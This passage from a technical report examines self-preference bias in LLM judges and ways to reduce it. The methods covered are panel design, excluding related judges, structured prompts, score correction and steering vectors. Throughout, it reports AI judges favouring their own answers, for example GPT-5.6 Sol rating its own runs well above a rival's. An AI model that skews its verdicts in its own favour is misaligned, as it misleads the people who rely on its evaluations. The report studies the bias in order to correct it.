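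These figures apply to one combination of switches. Covering all eight would take 160,000 judgments for ten models with 200 trials per pairing. Comparing two combinations removes any stable liking a judge has for a particular author, because the judges and answers stay the same. It doesn't remove variation between runs, so a researcher should repeat some combinations. In the data Żatuchin analysed, that variation was typically about 1 percentage point but much larger for one pairing.

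Statisticians often save money by running a balanced half of the combinations. With three switches, a balanced half would not separate the effect of the label from the interaction between style and layout. Redundant cues produce such interactions, so running only half could bring back the mistake the design is meant to prevent.

### Excluding related judges and widening the panel

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to exclude judges that wrote any of the answers. K-Bench shows that the exclusion has to cover the whole comparison. These are the average scores that Brueckner and colleagues report for the top two models:

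| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol's runs | Claude Opus 5's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average of all three | 8.04 | 7.61 |

If the evaluator discards only Sol's scores for its own runs, Sol's average rises to about 8.10 and its lead over Opus grows, because Sol's low score for Opus still counts. If Sol doesn't judge at all, Opus leads 8.22 to 8.10.

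The three judges came from three developers, which was meant to limit bias. Sol placed itself 1.50 points above Opus, and averaging the three judges' scores reduced that lead to 0.42. But the other two judges put Opus ahead by only about 0.1, so Sol's one-third share of the average was enough to reverse the order.

The rule for combining verdicts also changed which model led. Each judge recorded whether a run would fully satisfy the person who had asked for it. By majority vote, Opus succeeded in 75% of runs and Sol in 71%. When all three judges had to agree, Sol succeeded in 56% and Opus in 23%. Exactly two judges accepted 335 runs, and in 311 of those, Sol was the one that rejected the run. A majority vote limits the influence of one unusual judge, but in K-Bench it mostly reflects the standards that the other two share.

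Awuni and colleagues measured how often a panel's make-up changes the result. They compared a balanced panel of four families with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The outcome, either a win for one candidate or a tie, differed in 18.5% of comparisons, though some of that difference may come from ordinary disagreement between judges rather than family preference. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

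Excluding a judge can reduce accuracy, because Mahbub and Feng found harmful self-preference in the capable judges that evaluators usually want to use. Excluding Sol from K-Bench would remove the panel's strictest judge. No person scored the runs, so nobody knows whether that strictness was justified. A larger panel keeps such a judge but multiplies the cost, and judges that make the same mistakes add little independent evidence.

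### Structured scoring prompts

Yang and colleagues, who measured self-preference in 20 judges, also tested a new prompt. They had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than overall. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins the comparison. This is meant to give a familiar style less chance to influence every part of the verdict.

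The prompt reduced measured self-preference in four judges by an average of 31.5%. Most of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The reduction for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) averages about 19% if 31.5% is the mean of the four reductions, or about 10% if it is the fall in the mean score. The reduction for a typical judge may therefore be much smaller than 31.5%.

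All four judges favoured their own answers at the start. The study did not test the prompt on judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own answers unusually rarely. If the prompt makes every judge less likely to choose its own answers, it would increase such judges' bias against their own answers.

Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers, but they tested this on pairs at least 2.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the prompt could still lose information in closer cases. An answer with a serious factual error can win on depth, logic and clarity, because accuracy counts for only one vote in five. The longer procedure also costs more to run.

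Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict can reduce the influence of style, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the judge's preference for its own answers. In *Judging the Judges*, this reduced a measure of preference for formatted answers from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

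Any new prompt can also change how lenient a judge is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify answers as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although their accuracy rarely changed much. An evaluator who adopts a new prompt therefore has to regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

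*Judging the Judges* found that even judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Accuracy fell because the method discards verdicts that change with the order, including correct ones.

### Subtracting the estimated bias

An evaluator can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores. In the invented example, subtracting 0.9 from X's scores for its own answers would lower their average from 8.4 to 7.5, and the gap would then match the unrelated judges' gap.

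This corrects the average but not the individual scores. If X had added 2 points to a wrong answer and nothing to a correct one, the wrong answer would keep 1.1 undeserved points and the correct one would lose 0.9. Khullar and colleagues found similarly uneven bias when judges rated their own code.

The correction is also uncertain. If X still leads a rival by 0.3 points after the subtraction, and the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.2, the lead could easily be due to chance. An estimate from one kind of question also may not apply to another.

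Xu and colleagues measured how much a similar correction for elaborate style helped and hurt. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, then added empty elaboration to some of them regardless of quality. Each judge had to find the five answers that contained no false statements. The correction raised the share found using Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts from 50% to 82%. Five biased judges improved by 20 to 32 points, but the correction made no difference for the most capable judges. For a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

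The method assumes that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones, which was true here by construction. The correction helped less when quality and elaboration were correlated, and it made results worse once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. It also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the correction on a few answers with trusted scores. When they used at least ten such answers, no harmful correction passed their test in 6,000 decisions. An evaluator could test an own-model correction in the same way, though this would require some human grading.

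### Changing the judge's activations

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce self-preference inside the model by using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations as it runs. One method averages the activations separately for examples with biased and unbiased verdicts, then uses the difference between the two averages as the vector. The other searches for a vector that makes the unbiased verdict more likely.

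The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts by majority vote. The researchers sorted the judge's original verdicts into unjustified choices of its own summary, justified choices of its own summary and correct choices of GPT-3.5's. They then measured how many verdicts in each group changed. They built vectors from prompts that hid authorship and from prompts that stated it, and compared them with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good verdicts:

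| Method | Unjustified choices of its own | Justified choices of its own | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship stated | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authorship stated | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A perfect remedy would change every verdict in the first group and none in the others. Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the unjustified choices, but the averaged vectors also changed most of the justified ones. A judge that always chose the rival's summary would produce nearly the same result.

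The effect on overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of verdict is. Suppose that, of 100 verdicts, 30 are unjustified choices of the judge's own summary, 40 are justified choices of it and 30 are correct choices of the rival's, so the judge starts with 70 correct. The optimised vector with authorship hidden would leave about 65 correct, and the averaged vector about 57. Fine-tuning would raise the number to about 78, although it corrects only half of the unjustified choices. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on examples of all three kinds, so this result may be too favourable if the test reused those examples.

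Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the unjustified choices. The reminder takes almost no effort to add, but this result gives no reason to rely on it.

The vectors may also be based on the wrong examples, because some of the unjustified choices may reflect uncertainty rather than self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which shares several researchers with the steering study, argues that controlled measurements of self-preference should guide the choice of training examples. Researchers could use cases that still show self-preference under that paper's stricter baseline.

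A single vector may be too simple even with better examples. *LLM Self-Recognition* found that the signals distinguishing a model's own text are spread across the network. If some are redundant, suppressing one could leave the others intact, just as hiding a model's name leaves its style visible. Barzdukas and colleagues also suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the model's activations. Their evidence comes from one small judge and one main task, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.
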